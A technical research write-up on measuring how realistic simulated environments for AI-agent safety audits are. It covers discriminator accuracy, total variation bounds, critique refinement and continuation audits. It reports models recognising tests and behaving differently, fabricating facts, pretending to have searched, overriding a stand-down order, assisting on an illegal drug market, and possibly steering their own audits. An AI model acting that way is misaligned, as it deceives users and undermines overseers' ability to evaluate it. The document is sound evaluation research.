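Suppose a discriminator's accuracy is 50.5%, as in OpenAI's test, and it has judged enough trajectories to make sampling error negligible. If the discriminator is weak, the real and simulated environments could still differ a great deal. Even if it is the best possible discriminator, they could differ in ways that matter to a developer.

### From accuracy to total variation distance

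Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions, here those of real and simulated trajectories, give to any one event. An event is anything that a trajectory either contains or doesn't, such as a failed tool call, an odd error message or a lie to the user. If 30% of real trajectories and 10% of simulated ones contain a failed call, TV is at least 0.20, and it is exactly 0.20 if no other event, however complicated, differs by more. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, also describe TV as the fraction of one distribution's probability that would have to change to make it match the other.

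Lu and colleagues prove the link between TV and accuracy in a few lines. A discriminator calls some trajectories real and the rest simulated, and being called real is itself an event. Let *r* be the share of real trajectories that it calls real, and *f* the share of simulated ones that it calls real. With equal numbers of each,

accuracy = ½*r* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + (*r* − *f*)/2.

The difference *r* − *f* can't be larger than TV, because TV is the largest such difference for any event. The best possible discriminator uses the event for which the difference is largest, so

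best possible accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

In the failed-call example, the best rule is to label a trajectory real if it contains a failed call and simulated otherwise. This rule correctly labels 30% of the real trajectories and 90% of the simulated ones, for an accuracy of 60%.

Accuracy slightly above chance can reflect a sizeable difference between datasets. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests on artificial data, an event had a probability of 0.41 in one dataset and 0.35 in the other. The classifier's accuracy was 53.1%, about what a rule based on that event alone would achieve.

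A developer needs an upper bound on TV to guarantee that rates measured in the simulator are close to the real ones. A bound of 0.01 would be enough for many purposes. An agent that succeeds in 60% of real runs would then succeed in 59% to 61% of simulated ones. The same limit of one percentage point would apply to every other rate that can be computed from a trajectory, including rates of behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

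### Why a real discriminator gives only a lower bound

A discriminator may be less accurate than the best possible one, so an accuracy of *a* on single trajectories shows only that the total variation distance between real and simulated trajectories is at least 2*a* − 1. The distance could be much larger. For example, an accuracy of 50.5% shows that the probability of some event differs by at least one percentage point between the two, but sets no upper limit on the largest difference.

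Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* that the lower bound falls short of the true total variation distance (TV) by twice the gap between the discriminator's accuracy and the best possible accuracy. If the best possible accuracy is 65% and the discriminator reaches 50.5%, TV is 0.30 but the bound is 0.01.

With real trajectories, nobody knows the best accuracy a discriminator could achieve. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, therefore used artificial data for which they could calculate it. They generated data from a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions and fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to it. The best possible accuracy at telling the two apart was 65%, which means that the probability of some event differed between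 them by 30 percentage points. Neural networks with too few training examples or too few units still scored about 50%. Bischoff and colleagues warn that researchers can get a flattering score by putting too little effort into the classifier.

A pass therefore shows only that this discriminator, with these data, found no usable difference under this policy. A stronger discriminator, or the same one with more training data, might find a difference. The data also cover only the sessions the tester could include.

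The policy matters because it determines which parts of the environment the trajectories cover. If the agent never deletes a file, the test can't show how the simulator handles deletion. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) define a simulator as close to the real environment at the trajectory level only if the two are close under every policy of interest. They point out that a simulator that matches one policy's trajectories doesn't necessarily reproduce the environment's behavior in situations that policy rarely reaches. A simulator could be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which another policy could learn to visit repeatedly. A new model may also reach such a step if its actions differ from the recorded ones.

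### Converting a pairwise score

The formula for the best possible accuracy applies to single trajectories, but OpenAI's 50.5% comes from pairs. The conversion goes through AUROC.

Given one real and one simulated trajectory, the best possible judge computes the ratio of each trajectory's probability in the real environment to its probability in the simulation, and picks the one with the higher ratio as real. Its accuracy is the probability that a random real trajectory has a higher ratio than a random simulated one. This is also the AUROC of a discriminator that uses the ratio as its score. No other score gives a higher AUROC, so the best pairwise accuracy equals the best AUROC.

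AUROC is the area under a curve that shows, for every threshold, the share of simulated trajectories that the discriminator catches against the share of real ones that it wrongly flags. As Michel and Näf show, the gap between these two shares is never more than TV, and for the best possible discriminator it equals TV at one threshold. Straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve enclose an area of (1 + TV)/2. The best discriminator's curve never falls below those lines, so

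TV ≤ 2 × best AUROC − 1.

If 50.5% were the best possible pairwise accuracy, TV would be at most 0.01.

For a real judge, the tester needs a lower bound, and 2*a* − 1 can be too high because pairs are easier to judge than single trajectories. The curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal that represents guessing, so for a pairwise accuracy *a* the safe bound is

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − *a*)).

Pairwise accuracy was 88.4% for OpenAI's simulator without any aids, so the total variation distance (TV) was at least 0.52. The single-trajectory formula would have given a lower bound of 0.77. With all the aids, accuracy was 50.5%, which gives a lower bound of only 0.005.

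### Rare behaviour under a perfect discriminator

Suppose OpenAI's judge was the best possible one, so that the total variation distance was at most 0.01. The probability of any event could still differ by up to one percentage point between the real and simulated environments. That is 1,000 in 100,000 trajectories, far more than the rates safety researchers try to forecast.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The most common was presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise, which happened in about 322 of every 100,000 responses. The rarest was stating a suspicion of being evaluated, at 2.2 per 100,000. The table shows the best accuracy a discriminator could achieve on single responses if a simulation never produced a given behaviour but otherwise matched reality.

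| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 real responses | Best possible accuracy if it is missing from the simulation | Real responses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 322.3 | 50.16% | 930 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 50.06% | 2,700 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 50.02% | 8,500 |
| Voicing awareness of an evaluation | 2.2 | 50.001% | 136,000 |

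A simulation could lack any one of these behaviours and still pass a discriminator test with a margin of half a point.

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI's forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. They didn't run a discriminator test on these ChatGPT simulations, but if the missing cases had been the only difference between the simulated and real responses, even a perfect discriminator would have been right just 50.02% of the time.

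Total variation distance (TV) is a poor guide for forecasters because it measures absolute differences, and they care more about ratios. Williams and colleagues say they worry less about absolute errors than about rates that are wrong by a large factor. With a TV of 0.01, an event that occurs in half of all real runs would occur in 49% to 51% of simulated ones, which is close enough for most purposes. But at the same TV, an event that occurs in 0.5% of real runs could be three times as common in the simulation or never happen there.

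Finding such gaps from accuracy takes an impractical amount of data. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs 40 times in 100,000 real runs and never in simulation. The best possible accuracy is then 50.02%. Shrinking the 95% margin of error to 0.02 percentage points takes about 24 million classifications, and the test would still detect the difference only about half the time. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a 95% chance of detecting it requires about 68 million classifications.

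Counting the behaviour directly takes far fewer runs. About 7,500 real runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that it is rarer in simulation takes more runs, because one real case and no simulated ones could be due to chance. About 23,000 runs of each kind give a 95% chance of at least five real cases, and five real cases with no simulated ones would be statistically significant.

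The direct count is much more efficient because it isn't affected by lucky or unlucky guesses on the other 99,960 runs. The tester should therefore count any behaviour the simulation is meant to forecast, whatever the discriminator test shows.

Direct counts have limits too. The grader must make very few mistakes. If it wrongly flags one run in 1,000, it produces 100 false cases in 100,000 runs, far outnumbering the 40 real ones. The tester must also know about the behaviour in advance. When Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could expect to find new kinds that occurred in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 responses.

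Both methods are likely to miss much rarer events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest oversampling the conversations in which a failure is most likely and then correcting the estimate, but this would not help if the failure depends on an ability that the old conversations never require.

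### A few obvious fakes among many good ones

A total variation distance of 0.01 could mean that every simulated trajectory is slightly off, or that 99% are perfect and 1% are obvious fakes.

Michel and Näf tested nearly this case on artificial data. They drew 10,000 examples from one distribution and 10,000 from a copy in which about 1% of the examples came from a clearly different distribution. The best possible accuracy on this task is 50.5%. A random forest that labelled every example scoring above 0.5 as altered was right 49.9% of the time, with a p-value of 0.65. When they raised the cutoff to 0.7, the forest flagged only the highest-scoring examples, 75 from the altered set and 13 from the original. The p-value fell to 0.0009, although accuracy was still only 50.3%.

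A tester can use the same approach with any discriminator that gives scores, by comparing how many real and simulated trajectories score beyond an extreme cutoff. The tester has to choose the cutoff on separate data or use a method that accounts for trying several cutoffs. Michel and Näf provide a method that searches over all cutoffs and still gives a valid lower bound on TV.

Accuracy can be near chance even if the model recognises a few runs as simulated. This matters if the simulation is supposed to hide a test from the model. A model with an accuracy of 50.5% might be unable to tell that a run is simulated in 99% of simulated runs and certain in the remaining 1%. If it changes its behaviour only when it is certain, the behaviour that the test is meant to detect could disappear from exactly those runs.

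### Small flaws in long trajectories

The score also depends on how much of a trajectory the discriminator judges at once. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote prompts for two tests. In the first, a judge sees the conversation so far and scores the next tool response from 0 (certainly simulated) to 1 (certainly real). In the second, the judge picks which of two whole transcripts of the same task came from a real environment. A simulator can do very well on the first test and badly on the second.

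Suppose 1% of simulated tool responses contain a tell, such as an error message that the real tool never prints. The best possible accuracy on a single response is 50.5%, because the other 99% of simulated responses are indistinguishable from real ones. But a single tell identifies a whole trajectory as simulated. If tells occur independently, the probability that a trajectory with 200 tool calls contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The best possible accuracy on whole trajectories is then about 93%.

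| Tool calls judged together | Simulated trajectories with at least one tell | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 54.8% |
| 50 | 39% | 69.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 93.3% |
| 500 | 99% | 99.7% |

Williams and colleagues compared only final turns, but ten-turn sessions are common in agentic work. If each turn in a simulated session had an independent 1% chance of containing a sign that it was simulated, a discriminator's best possible accuracy would be 50.5% on one turn and 54.8% on a ten-turn session.

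Even a flaw that sometimes appears in real responses can help identify a simulated trajectory over many calls. Suppose an unusual phrase appears in 1.5% of simulated responses and 0.5% of real ones. The best accuracy on one response is again 50.5%. Over 200 calls, a simulated trajectory contains the phrase three times on average and a real one once. A discriminator that labels a trajectory simulated if the phrase appears at least twice is right about 77% of the time.

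Bischoff and colleagues found the same effect when they shifted every measurement in a dataset by a quarter of its standard deviation. Each measurement looked well matched on its own, but a classifier separated the shifted data from the original more easily as the number of measurements grew. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the best possible accuracy is 55% with one measurement, 65% with 10 and 89% with 100.

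These calculations assume that flaws are spread evenly over the trajectories. If all the flaws come from one rarely used tool, they may be concentrated in a few trajectories. In the extreme case where 1% of trajectories contain all the flaws, the best accuracy on whole trajectories stays at 50.5%.

Some flaws can't be detected from a single response. Suppose the simulator makes up a new, plausible delivery date each time the agent looks up the same order. A judge that sees one response at a time can do no better than guess, but one that sees two lookups of the same order can identify the simulation with near certainty.

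The tester should therefore judge whole trajectories of the length the simulator will produce in use. A perfect discriminator would achieve the 93% in the table, but a prompted judge that reads 200 tool responses may overlook the one that reveals the simulation. It can help to score each response separately, with the earlier conversation in view, and then combine the scores. For example, the tester could call a trajectory simulated if its most suspicious response scores above a threshold chosen using trajectories outside the final test.

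### Situations missing from the simulation

Sometimes the flaw in a simulated environment is that certain situations never occur, even though nothing in any single trajectory is wrong. A judge that looks for mistakes will not find this flaw.

Suppose 4% of real sessions include a service outage, and the simulator's services always work. An outage proves that a session is real, but the other 96% of real sessions look exactly like simulated ones, so the best possible accuracy on single sessions is 52%.

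Now suppose the discriminator sees batches of 20 sessions, each either all real or all simulated. The probability that a real batch contains at least one outage is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. If the discriminator calls every batch with an outage real and every other batch simulated, its accuracy is about 78%. With batches of 100 sessions, it would be right 99% of the time.

Larger batches leave the tester with fewer judgments, but in this example the higher accuracy more than makes up for it. With 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated sessions, the best discriminator gets about 1,040 of 2,000 right when it judges them one at a time. Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. When the same sessions are grouped into 100 batches of 20, the discriminator gets about 78 batches right, which guessing would almost never achieve.

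Batches also help prompted judges. A judge given a real batch and a simulated one can detect that only one contains outages. However, 40 long sessions may not fit in its context, so the tester might have to replace each one with a short list of its tool calls, errors and delays.

If the tester already suspects that outages are missing, counting them is simpler than using batches. In 1,000 sessions of each kind, the real set would contain about 40 outages and the simulated set none. Batches are more useful for finding missing situations that nobody has thought to count, such as users who change their minds or files that another program has locked.

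A simulation can also miss a rare behaviour because it leaves out the situation that triggers it. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of sessions that have an outage and in no others. If 4% of real sessions have an outage, the agent misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 real sessions, as in the earlier example. In a simulation without outages, it never misbehaves, so the developer forecasts a rate of zero. The discriminator could miss the difference of 4 percentage points in outages, and it would have practically no chance of noticing the difference of 0.04 percentage points in misbehaviour.

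### What the test can rule out

A clear failure is strong evidence that simulated and real trajectories differ, unless leakage explains it. If a discriminator correctly classifies 80% of single trajectories, TV is at least 0.60, so the probability of some event differs by at least 60 percentage points between the two. A stronger discriminator can't overturn this result. The trajectories that the discriminator labels most confidently often show the developer where the problem is.

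A difference that a discriminator can detect may not matter for the simulator's purpose. Dann and colleagues describe an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is easy to recognise but predicts every policy's results perfectly. A coding simulator that always prints file sizes in the wrong unit might be similarly harmless for training, but the same flaw could ruin a test that is supposed to look real.

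High scores are also of little use for comparing simulators. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two models to images of the handwritten digit 1 from MNIST, a standard dataset. One model's images looked noticeably better, but a classifier told both models' images from the real ones with 100% accuracy. A developer who improves a simulator from terrible to mediocre may therefore see no change in the score.

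A pass is the strongest evidence against large differences that the discriminator is likely to detect. Tao and colleagues prove for bell-shaped distributions that a suitable classifier estimates TV more accurately when the two distributions are further apart. If the distributions don't overlap, the estimate can be exact even with little data. A suitable classifier is therefore unlikely to score 50% when the best possible accuracy is 95%, but it could easily do so when the best is 52%. The proof doesn't cover long text transcripts, and nobody knows what type of classifier is suitable for them.

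For those transcripts, planted defects can replace the proof. Suppose a judge catches 80% of cases where a file's contents contradict an earlier edit, and guesses on everything else. If its accuracy on the simulator is at most 51%, such contradictions occur in at most 2.5% of simulated trajectories, since a higher share would have raised the accuracy above 51%. The developer can compare this upper bound on one kind of flaw with the rate that the simulator's purpose allows.

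In OpenAI's test, the judge could clearly recognise invented files and logs when the simulator had no aids. Its accuracy fell to near chance when the simulator had them, which is good evidence that the aids removed most of the differences the judge had been using. The result is much weaker evidence about differences the judge could never detect.

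## Using the test to improve the simulator

When a discriminator picks out the simulation in 90% of pairs, the developer has to find out which cues it used. Some will be worth fixing, but others will have no effect on the agent.

### Finding the cues

The easiest place to start is with the explanations a prompted judge usually gives for its choices. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers read some of the judge's explanations from audits that test whether a model flatters its users. They noted three recurring complaints: the topic was harmful or sensitive, the conversation unfolded like a tidy story, or the user behaved unrealistically (such as by writing flawlessly in the middle of a crisis). They then had another model check every explanation for each complaint.

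The researchers also counted the complaints in cases where the judge had mistaken a real conversation for the audit. It often cited a harmful topic in these cases too, but rarely a tidy story or an unrealistic user. The judge therefore treats harmful topics as a sign of an audit even in real conversations, while the other two complaints point to flaws in the audits.

Fixing a cue that the judge cites doesn't necessarily raise the win rate. Giving the auditor access to a generator that had seen many real WildChat prompts raised the win rate for the first user message alone from 23% to 47%, and the share of comparisons in which the judge cited unrealistic users fell from 21% to 7%. But the win rate for whole audits didn't improve, because the judge could still recognise them by their topic and structure.

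To see why this happens, suppose each simulated transcript contains several independent tells and the judge catches each one 80% of the time. If the judge catches none, it guesses.

| Tells in each simulated transcript | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 50% |

Fixing the first two tells raises the win rate by less than 10 percentage points, while fixing the last one raises it by 40. A developer who tries one fix at a time and keeps only those that clearly raise the win rate could discard necessary fixes. Planting each tell in real sessions also helps, because it tests that tell in isolation.

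If the classifier uses numerical features, the developer can measure each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the test trajectories. If accuracy falls from 85% to 70% when the number of failed tool calls is shuffled, the classifier relies heavily on that number. The developer needs to shuffle features together if they carry the same information, such as a session's length in words and in turns, because otherwise the classifier can still get that information from the unshuffled feature.

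Removing a cue from the transcripts works with any discriminator. After running agents inside real harnesses, Ahlqvist and colleagues deleted the system prompts, tool definitions and system reminders from the transcripts and had the judges compare them again. For most models, the audits still did better than standard ones. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the win rate fell back to roughly the standard level, so its improvement had come from the harness's text.

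For each cue, the developer should then ask whether the agent would see it and whether it could change what the agent does.

| Cue | Would the agent see it? | Could it change the agent's behaviour? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logger's timestamp format | No | No | Remove it from the data |
| Test durations in whole seconds | Yes | Only if the agent suspects a test | Fix it if the simulation must hide a test |
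| Tools that never fail | Not from one session | Yes, because failures often provoke misbehaviour | Add failures at the real rate |
| A file that contradicts an earlier edit | Yes | Yes, the agent may repeat the edit | Fix it for any use |
| A high-stakes scenario | Yes | Yes, and the test may be about exactly that | Keep it and compare it with real high-stakes sessions |

The agent's own reasoning can help answer the first question. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the model Kimi K3 remarked that an identifier invented by the auditor looked like a "fake mocked value". The agent noticed that cue, whether or not a judge would have.

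### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues automated this cycle of finding and fixing cues, and applied it to every action the auditor takes. They call the method critique refinement. Whenever the auditor has to write something, such as a user message or a tool response, the following happens:

1. The auditor writes a candidate.
2. A copy of the model under test reads the conversation so far and the candidate, then writes a critique explaining how to make the candidate look more like real use.
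3. The auditor revises the candidate.
4. Another copy of the model under test compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use. The winner becomes the champion.
5. The auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 with the champion.

In the main version, the auditor runs four of these chains in parallel, each with two rounds of critique. The best draft from each chain then enters a knockout bracket, and only the winner goes into the conversation. A single action therefore takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons.

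In the comparison prompt, the researchers tell the model that one version comes from real use and the other from an audit, although the auditor wrote both. The model must answer without reasoning first, because they wanted to capture the immediate impressions that might make an agent suspicious during a task.

The researchers ran standard and refined audits on 149 scenarios. As described earlier, each model judged its own audits against the 40 real transcripts.

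| Model under test | Standard audits | After critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Refinement improved the win rate for every model, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised more than nine audits in ten. The models also less often voiced suspicion that they were being tested. One of the researchers checked this by rating 65 transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, nearly all without knowing which method had produced them. In 52 matched pairs of audits, the model showed less suspicion in the refined audit in 31 pairs and more in 4.

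Most of the improvement came from the critiques. With Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of critique in a single chain raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight candidates without critique barely raised it. A critique identifies what to change, and later rounds can build on the result. Extra candidates without critiques tend to have the same flaws, because the same auditor wrote them all.

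### The deployment harness

Critique refinement improves what the auditor writes, but in standard Petri the auditor also makes up the system prompt and the tool definitions. To avoid this, Ahlqvist and colleagues built DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), which runs the model under test inside a real coding harness: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. DISH intercepts the requests between the harness and the model, so the auditor can still supply the user's messages and the tool responses. The model gets the same system prompt, tool definitions and reminders as in real use.

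The researchers tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each. The win rate rose by 12 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6. It rose much less for the other models, from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5, from 1% to 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 2% for Opus 4.7. Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

Combining DISH with four rounds of critique gave the highest win rate for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5. This fits the calculation above, since each method removes tells that the other leaves. DISH alone did not reduce how often the models voiced suspicion, but adding the critiques did.

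The two methods did not combine as well when the auditor re-created ordinary sessions from a real user's first message. Each usually helped on its own, but using both was not consistently better than using the more effective one. The researchers don't know why.

### Cost and the alternative of more attempts

Critique refinement costs 18 to 29 times as much as a standard audit. With Sonnet 4.6, the cost per audit rises from $0.93 to about $19, or from about $140 to $2,900 for all 149 scenarios. These figures assume that the software reuses repeated text efficiently. The researchers' software didn't, and they spent about $38 per audit.

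A developer could spend that money on more attempts instead. To compare the two options, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the standard auditor return to earlier points in the conversation and try something else, and raised its limit from 30 turns to 235. A typical audit had five to nine branches, depending on the model. With efficient software, this cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as critique refinement.

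Even the most realistic branch was less realistic than a refined audit. With Sonnet 4.6, that branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits and 9% for standard ones. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it did about as well as a standard audit.

The extra attempts were better at provoking misbehaviour. Two judge models rated how concerning the agent's behaviour was, and the worst branch scored higher than the refined audit for all three models tested. But later branches often strayed from the auditor's instructions. Without the branches that strayed, the worst branch scored 0.36 for Sonnet 4.6, almost the same as the 0.35 for refined audits.

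Running more attempts therefore makes sense for a developer who wants to find as many kinds of misbehaviour as possible and doubts that the model is hiding any. If the model might behave well because it recognises the test, the developer has more reason to make the simulator realistic.

### How realism changed the test

Each audit has an instruction describing the behaviour to test, and refinement made the auditor follow it less closely. The instruction-following score fell most for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73. Most situations that audits are meant to test are unusual, so making an action look more ordinary often weakens the test.

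Ahlqvist and colleagues traced GPT-5.5's larger drop to its critiques. On ten scenarios where audits tended to stray, they replaced one copy of GPT-5.5 at a time with Opus 4.8. The auditor followed its instructions better only when Opus wrote the critiques. Opus mentioned the audit's specific aim in about 49% of its critiques, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

The researchers had already tried to prevent this. In their prompts, they told the critic not to contradict the instruction and reminded the auditor of it on every turn. Halfway through, they sent the auditor another message urging it to carry the instruction out. Even so, a few of the GPT-5.5 audits ran out of turns on routine work and never reached the test.

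Audits that did reach the test also changed, with less blunt harmful requests, a longer build-up and less pressure on the agent. In one scenario, the agent monitors emissions at a power station and can send an alert to the regulator. In the standard audit, the plant had exceeded its limits and falsified its reports. GPT-5.5 discovered this, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. In the refined audit, the plant hadn't exceeded any limit, the manager was reachable and nobody was about to submit a false report. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the authorised channel and left the remaining decisions to management.

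GPT-5.5 behaved better in the second audit, but the emergency that had provoked its earlier behavior was gone, so the audit can't show whether GPT-5.5 would have acted differently in a realistic version of the same emergency.

For Sonnet 4.6, refinement had the opposite effect. One scenario makes the agent a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. When the system prompt stated this openly and the user asked for MDMA, Sonnet refused nine times. In the refined audit, the prompt looked like one for ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a regular customer. Sonnet searched for sellers and returned a ranked list before refusing on the next turn.

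Across all scenarios, the number of audits in which Sonnet clearly went along with a request that looked legitimate rose from 4 to 19, and the number in which GPT-5.5 took drastic action on its own initiative fell from 13 to 5. Neither change can be attributed only to the models being less suspicious, because the refined audits tested them in different situations. Isolating the effect of realism would require keeping the request, the evidence and the pressure the same while changing only how real they look.

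### When the score becomes the target

A simulator tuned to raise its win rate can do so without becoming more realistic. The easiest way is to drop the hard situations, since an ordinary session usually looks more real than one with a dilemma. The developer should therefore reject any simulated session that no longer contains the situation it was meant to test before comparing the rest for realism.

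Selecting simulators by a judge's score can also reward the judge's mistakes. Suppose the score is the sum of the candidate's realism and an unrelated error, such as a bias toward tidy output, and that both vary equally across candidates. If the developer always keeps the candidate with the highest score, on average half of the gain in score is real and half is error. A second judge with different errors would detect only the real half, but one with the same bias would confirm the full gain.

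A rising win rate can mean that the simulation has become easier to tell apart from real use. In an earlier version of their experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the model under test and the judge. Haiku preferred standard audits to real transcripts in 66% of pairs, and after eleven rounds of critique it preferred the audits in 83%. Reversing Haiku's answers would therefore have identified the real transcript more often after the critique than before.

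Whether that is a problem depends on the purpose. Haiku's average score for voicing suspicion fell from 0.24 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is useful if the aim is to hide the test from Haiku. But a developer who wants the simulation to match real use should stop at a 50% win rate, or at the win rate of comparable real sessions. Critique refinement instead always keeps the version that looks most real.

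Using the model under test as critic and selector helps because its own sense of realism determines whether it will suspect a test. But it also gives the model influence over its own test. A model that wanted an easier audit could recommend changes that remove the temptation and present them as improvements in realism. GPT-5.5's critiques had a similar effect, though probably unintentionally. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no signs of collusion but didn't investigate it in depth. They expect it would be discoverable in current models.

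The remedy for these problems is to keep one discriminator out of the tuning and use it only for the final measurement. The researchers partly did this for their coding audits by having GPT-5.5 judge the audits of Opus 4.8 and vice versa. DISH and the critiques each still raised the win rate, and combining them still worked best, though the size of the gains depended on the judge. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't specific to one judge. However, both judges are prompted language models, and they could miss the same flaws that a trained classifier would catch.

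The developer should also keep some real transcripts out of the tuning, as the comparison with more attempts shows. When Ahlqvist and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6's most realistic branch and scored it against the same real transcripts, its win rate was 26%, compared with 9% for standard audits. When they chose the branch using half of the transcripts and scored it against the other half, the win rate was 18%. About half of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing branches that happened to do well against those particular transcripts. With Opus 4.8, the entire gain disappeared when they split the transcripts this way.

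The final measurement must also compare simulated sessions with real ones. In tests with Opus 4.7 on ordinary coding tasks, the judge preferred DISH sessions to standard Petri sessions 59% of the time. But against real sessions, DISH won 13.6% of the time, slightly less than standard Petri's 15.8%. Critique refinement relies entirely on comparisons between simulated versions, so it could select changes that don't bring the simulation closer to real sessions.

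Another approach is to keep improving the discriminator as the simulator improves, as OpenAI did over its eight rounds. Training both models against each other is harder. In the prompt generator work, this was tried with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was rewarded for writing prompts that the other labelled real. The training was unstable and never converged, and it was soon abandoned. Even if such a pair converges, the developer still needs a separate discriminator to find out whether the simulator is realistic or has only learned to fool the one it was trained with.

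### Continuing a real session

The auditor has less to invent if the simulation starts in the middle of a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* does this with 100 public Claude Code sessions. A language model picks a point in each session where the test scenario would fit naturally. The recording up to that point becomes the prefix, and the auditor plays the user and the tools for at most three more exchanges.

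Three scenarios tested whether coding agents exceed their instructions. In one, the agent's login fails while a colleague's valid credentials are in a nearby file. In another, the agent has to change a file that turns out to be read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions, and the agent should answer without changing anything.

The researchers measured realism on 90 audits that continued ten of these sessions. The original sessions had an average win rate of 43% against other real sessions, and the continuations averaged 42%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.0 percentage points worse to 1.5 better for the continuations. Cutting both versions to the same length barely changed the results. When the auditor had to invent the whole session for the same scenarios, the win rate was only 29%.

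The prefix probably accounts for much of this result. The session an audit continued explained 92% of the variation in its win rate, while the scenario and the model under test together explained less than 1%. The judge read the prefix along with the continuation, so a large part of each transcript was real. If the prefix decided the judge's choice in 80% of comparisons, and the simulated ending lowered the win rate by 10 points in the other 20%, the overall rate would fall by only 2 points, which is within the interval.

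A real prefix is still a clear improvement when an unrealistic opening could affect the agent's behavior. To test whether the continuation is realistic, the judge would have to compare it with what happened next in the same session, as in OpenAI's test. The judge should also be a stronger model than the auditor, or at least a different one. Here, DeepSeek V4 Flash filled both roles, so it may have missed flaws typical of its own writing.

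A real prefix also creates a new cue, because Claude wrote the agent's side of every prefix, while the models under test were Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers checked only whether a model suspected a test, but a model might notice that it hadn't written the earlier messages and behave differently without suspecting one.

Continuation audits don't always reach the situation they are meant to test. In the scenario with the colleague's credentials, the agent sometimes never ran a command that would have revealed them. The auditor was prompted not to steer the agent, which kept the session natural but meant the agent might not find the credentials. If the agent finds them in 50 of 100 audits and misuses them in 5, a developer should report both the misuse rate across all audits (5%) and the rate among audits where the agent found the credentials (10%).

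## Testing whether results carry over to the real environment

A discriminator test compares simulated trajectories with real ones, so it can cover only what some agent has already done in the real environment. There are no real trajectories from an unreleased agent, or of an action that no agent has taken yet, such as closing a customer's account with a tool that older models used only to look accounts up. Developers often build simulators for these cases, and improving the discriminator doesn't provide the missing trajectories.

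### One step off the recorded path

A simulator that copies recorded responses can hide this gap. Suppose a tool simulator stores every call and response from a recorded session, and returns the stored response whenever the agent repeats a call. If the old model repeats its session exactly, all of the simulator's output is real text, and even a perfect discriminator does no better than chance. That score doesn't measure how realistic the simulator's responses are for calls that aren't in the recording.

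A new model will soon make a call that differs from the recording. If each call has a 5% chance of being the first to differ, 36% of sessions still match the recording after 20 calls, 8% after 50, and 0.6% after 100. A test on short sessions would therefore include a lot of text copied from the recording, while a developer who runs long sessions would get mostly invented text.

Copying a recorded response can also give the wrong result when the recording contains the same call. Suppose the old model edited a file, ran the tests and got one failure. The new model fixes the bug and runs the same command, but a simulator that matches calls by their wording returns the old failure. That response came from a real terminal, so a judge looking for invented text will find none. But the new model is wrongly told that its fix failed, and it may break working code or tamper with the test. OpenAI's simulator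 could avoid this for local code by running the tests in a container. It could not do this for a remote service that the agent's earlier requests would have changed.

Simulated users have the same problem. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replay real sessions in which people worked with an agent on web apps, games and other products, but replace the person with a simulated user. When the new agent produces a different draft, the original transcript doesn't show what the real user would have said about it. If the simulated user repeats the original complaint, the wording is authentic, but the new draft may not have the flaw it describes.

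### Testing the simulator with a different agent

Developers can narrow the gap by leaving some of the real data out of the simulator. This requires two older agents that have both worked in the real environment. Developers build the simulator from only the first agent's sessions, run the second agent in it, and compare the results with the second agent's real sessions.

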